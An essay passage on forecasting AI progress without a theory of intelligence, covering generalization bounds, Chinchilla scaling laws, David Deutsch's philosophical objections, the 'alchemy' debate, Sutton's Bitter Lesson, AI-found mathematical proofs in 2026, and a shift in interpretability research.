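A bad rule can look good by luck, and the more rules there are to choose from, the more likely it is that at least one of them has been lucky. More examples make such luck rarer.

This is useful for a small model. A model with 100 adjustable 16-bit numbers has 2^1600 possible settings. With 100,000 examples and δ at 5%, the gap is at most 7.5 percentage points.

AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million images. At 16 bits per parameter, the same formula allows a gap of 1,665 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this guarantee is true but useless. Lowering the allowed gap to five points would have required 133 billion images. AlexNet's actual error in the contest that made it famous was about 15%, with five guesses allowed per image.

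More refined classical bounds replace the count of rules with other measures of a model's flexibility, but they have the same problem. Chiyuan Zhang, Benjamin Recht and others showed why in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They replaced the correct labels on 50,000 small pictures in ten categories with random ones, then trained standard networks on them in the usual way. The networks learned every random label. A network trained like this can only guess on new pictures and will be wrong nine times in ten, while the same network trained on the true labels does well. A guarantee that depends only on the type of network and the number of examples has to cover both cases, so it can't explain why the network does well with true labels. The explanation has to involve the data and the training process.

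Some newer bounds use the number of bits needed to describe a network after compression instead of its number of parameters, and a few of them give meaningful guarantees for language models. They resemble Solomonoff's preference for short programs. But all these results are about new examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. Learning theory doesn't define intelligence, and it isn't meant to predict whether a system trained on a great deal of text will be able to run a laboratory, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

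### From scaling laws to abilities

The most successful predictions about large networks came from measurement. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it does so. For each token, researchers take the probability the model gave to what actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

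loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Applied to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to an imaginary larger one, the formula gives:

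| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |

Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher but divided it between model size and data as the research recommended. It did better on nearly every test despite being a quarter of the size, and companies changed how they trained their models as a result.

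The formula's constants are less certain than they look. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted it in 2024 and got 1.82 for the unpredictability of text instead of 1.69. The original formula's prediction for the imaginary model is slightly below 1.82, which would be the lowest possible value if the new estimate is right.

As Yudkowsky pointed out about OpenAI's chart, predicting a model's loss is not the same as predicting its abilities. With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the imaginary model raises the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token from 14% to 16%. Nobody could work out from those two percentages whether the larger model can find a bug in a program.

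One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that goes from guessing these digits at random to getting every one right lowers its average loss by only 0.0002, so it could learn arithmetic without anyone noticing a change in the loss curve.

Most useful tasks take many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 30-step task 4% of the time, and at 98% a step it will succeed 55% of the time. Smooth improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability to anyone who sees only finished tasks. The scaling formula also covers only the first stage of training, and leaves out the reinforcement learning and tools that later turned language models into agents.

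In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for how sudden abilities can produce a smooth curve. They supposed that a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), then a network that has learned the first *n* skills has a remaining loss roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. The loss then follows a smooth power law, like the terms in the DeepMind formula, even though the network learns each skill all at once. Forecasting with this explanation would require a list of the skills and how often each is needed, which nobody has for language.

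Direct forecasts of abilities have worked in some cases. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But on a test of whether a model can judge a past decision without being swayed by how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

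Scaling laws therefore predict well the resources needed to reach a given loss. But no law connects a loss to human-level work, so Cotra had to base her estimate of the required compute on brains and evolution.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make the main recent case that a better theory is coming. They concede that understanding is still "primitive", that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. But they argue that researchers now have the beginnings of a mechanics of learning, which would describe how a network changes during training much as physics describes how forces move objects.

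Optimists about a theory of intelligence argue mainly that training can be fully observed. Researchers know the equation that updates the network, and they can record every parameter at every step. Few sciences have such good access to what they study. A theory is still difficult to find because billions of parameters interact with each other and with data that nobody has managed to describe simply.

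One of the regularities they list is the "edge of stability". Each training step moves the network downhill on its loss by an amount that depends on a chosen step size, η. In a valley with curvature λ, one step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, so the simple theory implies that training should fail. In experiments, however, the curvature of real networks often rises to about 2/η and hovers there while the loss keeps falling. This regularity gives precise, testable predictions, such as that the curvature should settle near 200 when the step size is 0.01.

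Theory has also begun to save money. Researchers studying how networks behave as their width approaches infinity found how to adjust settings such as the step size as a network grows, so engineers can tune a small network and reuse the settings in a large one. In one demonstration, settings from a network of 40 million parameters worked well in one of 6.7 billion, and the tuning cost 7% as much as training the large network once.

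Simon and colleagues want their theory to make predictions, mainly about averages such as loss, and they list predicting the scaling laws themselves as an open problem. They don't attempt to define intelligence. A mature version of the theory might give much better answers about resources and eventually about abilities, but for now the paper's title is a fairly confident forecast.

### Deutsch's argument that philosophy must come first

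No existing theory passes all three tests, and the physicist David Deutsch argued in 2012 that this would stop anyone from building AGI. Deutsch is a pioneer of quantum computation, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published a short version of his essay. The argument runs as follows:

1. AGI must be possible. The laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to imitate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory.
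2. People differ from all other known things in creating new explanations. They do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described.
3. Nobody understands this process well enough to specify it, so nobody can write the program.
4. More work on machines that turn experience, rewards and punishments into ideas will not help, because knowledge doesn't come from experience in that way.
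5. The missing piece is therefore philosophical, and researchers need it before they can begin.

In 2012, the year of AlexNet, Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that no one was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. But unlike most people who cite the slow record, he did not conclude that success was far away. He thought it plausible that only a single idea was missing, because humans have general intelligence and apes don't, yet their DNA differs only slightly. He argued that this idea has to come before AGI, but did not predict when it would.

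David Deutsch used calendars to argue against learning from experience. He had seen years beginning with "19" thousands of times, yet was not surprised when one began with "20". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* replied that this refutes only a very crude kind of learning. A learner that sees only the first two digits will predict "19" again, but one that has seen all the years from 1900 to 1999 can find the rule "add one", which is short and fits the data, and will predict 2000. Solomonoff induction does this in principle, and Deutsch did not mention it.

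The same commenter said that creativity is just search. Another answered that this was correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is just physics. Like a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves, a program that tests every possible hypothesis would never finish. This is a good reply, and it shifts the disagreement to how to search efficiently. Engineers might solve that problem by experiment without settling any question in philosophy.

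The argument from DNA also has a gap. If intelligence needs four components and apes have three, the fourth may be small, but a programmer starting from nothing has to build all four.

Evolution is the hardest case for Deutsch's view that AI needs a theory of intelligence, because it produced people without one. He could reasonably answer that variation and selection are a kind of guessing and criticism, and that evolution took billions of years. But if a blind process can produce minds that create explanations, a theory can't be strictly necessary, and the dispute is about how much longer building AI takes without one.

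### Steam engines, alchemy and the bitter lesson

AI researchers had their own argument about theory in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won a prize at the field's main conference for their ten-year-old paper. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, full of tricks that work well but nobody understands. Dreyfus had used the word in 1965 to mean that the field was failing. Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they did not mean "alchemy" as an insult, since alchemy had produced practical results.

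In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had done real harm, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, when nobody could prove that training them would converge. He compared preferring methods because they come with theorems to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

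In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let researchers explain their methods to each other and to newcomers, and that he was not asking for more mathematics. So he and LeCun disagreed less than they seemed to, and neither thought that progress had to wait for a theory.

The steam engine is a good example of what theory adds. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of such engines in 1824. It led to a formula for the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

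maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*cold / *T*hot

The temperatures are in kelvin, which start from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the maximum efficiency is 1 − 303/373, or 19%. Newcomen's engines managed around 1% and Watt's a few per cent. An engineer in 1780 could build a better engine without knowing this limit, but couldn't have said whether it was 5% or 90%. Similarly, people who forecast AI can see that the machines are improving but have no formula for where the improvement stops.

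LeCun's list is limited evidence because he chose inventions that worked. Inventors also spent centuries on perpetual-motion machines without a theory, and thermodynamics later showed that such machines are impossible. Alchemists made useful discoveries but never made gold, because no chemical reaction turns one element into another. Sometimes the theory comes first. Einstein described the physics behind the laser in 1917, and the first laser appeared in 1960. Windows on Theory also compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. People had used ciphers for centuries, but two strangers couldn't agree on a secret key over a public line until new theory in the 1970s made it possible. So history doesn't support Deutsch's claim that theory has to come first, but tinkering without a theory may fail.

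In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same sequence in several fields. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress stalled, and a general method that used far more compute overtook their programs.

Deep search won in chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play. Search also won in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In the 1970s, statistical methods that did more calculation beat speech recognition programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features, such as edges and cylinders, with networks that learn. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as compute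 grows, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds.

Sutton's history is the best evidence against Lighthill's assumption that people must supply the knowledge. It is less decisive against Deutsch, because both he and Sutton want machines that can discover things, rather than ones that contain what people have discovered. But Sutton thinks search and learning are enough to build such machines, while Deutsch thinks the essential method is still missing.

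All of Sutton's examples had a clear score, such as a game won or a word transcribed correctly. The lesson is therefore weaker, as reinforcement learning is, for problems without such a score, like deciding what is worth explaining. Sutton himself has doubted that language models are a good example of the lesson, because they learn from what people have written rather than from their own experience.

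### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has very hard problems and answers that a computer can check, and in the autumn of 2026 AI solved several of its most famous problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Armstrong and colleagues had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs a new idea. Alpöge guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

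The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person would have had to read about 200 lines a second to finish it in that time. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked and confirmed both versions.

Two results from October needed less human help or settled more. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and with it two other central conjectures in analysis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model, with no human input, found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it independently.

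These results are hard to reconcile with the fourth step of Deutsch's argument. He compared building an AGI out of experience and rewards to curing infections by balancing the bodily humours. Companies trained these models on text and rewards without anyone first having to explain creativity, and the models then found ideas that mathematicians had looked for and missed.

They also count against a common description of language models. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls a model a dense set of numerical rules for moving words towards their most plausible neighbours. Many computer science papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the most plausible way to continue the literature was to treat it as true. A model that only followed the literature would have been unlikely to refute the hypothesis.

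### Whether such systems have general intelligence

Deutsch gave a reply before the proofs, in Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. He said that language models help him write perhaps twice as fast and are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of AGI. He contrasted adding 357 to 753 with gardening. The addition has a well-defined objective, and he called it mindless. A gardener has no fixed idea of the garden and keeps guessing what it should be while working on it. By this standard, proving a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859 is like the addition, however hard it is, because the objective was already set.

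In *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, John Palfrey (2026) makes a similar point without the philosophy. Palfrey, whose foundation funds work on AI and democracy, accepts that AI is solving problems that scientists had failed to solve for decades, but says it can't decide which questions are worth asking. The useless test designs that METR found partly support this, but Palfrey gives no reason why the limit should be permanent.

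The distinction between solving problems and choosing them is real, but it makes Deutsch's AGI a different target from human-level AI. Most intellectual work is solving problems that someone else has set. If proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require general intelligence, then most of what engineers, lawyers and accountants do presumably doesn't either. A machine could do nearly all of it and still not meet Deutsch's standard, so even if he is right, his argument is little help in predicting when machines will do people's work.

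A commentary in *Nature* argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models have enough breadth and depth across mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. Salvaggio replies that engineers build these models to produce the signs of intelligence, so treating those signs as proof of intelligence is circular. This is a good objection to judging a model by its conversation, since a model trained on human writing will sound human whatever is going on inside it. The objection doesn't apply to a proof in Lean, because a computer checks each step and persuasive language makes no difference.

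Deutsch has been inconsistent about what would change his mind. He told Sana that the sign of AGI would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything in a machine, and that someone could then write the program. But SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a public conversation on 24 September 2025 in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked about a future model, GPT-8, that worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

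This second answer is better because it names a result that could prove him wrong. It also no longer requires a theory to come first, since GPT-8 could pass without anyone having one. But he is also inconsistent. In nav.al's *Deutsch Files III* he says that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, which would mean nobody can prove that language models are heading away from it.

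### Looking inside the models

Altman's test also has a weakness, because a language model can give a fluent account of why it chose a problem even if that account is false. To check the account, researchers would have to look at what happened inside the model, which is the aim of interpretability research.

A model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and turns these back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers learned a great deal from earlier tools for decoding activations, but that the tools' output was itself complex. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed form, which here is ordinary text that people can read.

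On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the Riemann proof, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain the mechanisms of neural networks fully, which had proven difficult. Translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic already used such tools to help monitor its models, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, had described a comparable shift towards tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

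The people who build AI systems expect them to keep improving faster than anyone can explain them. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that the technology was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, as Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026) reports. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Both claims can be true, just as steam engines improved in Watt's day before thermodynamics explained them. But without that understanding, researchers usually learn what a new model can do by testing it after training, when a forecast is no longer needed.
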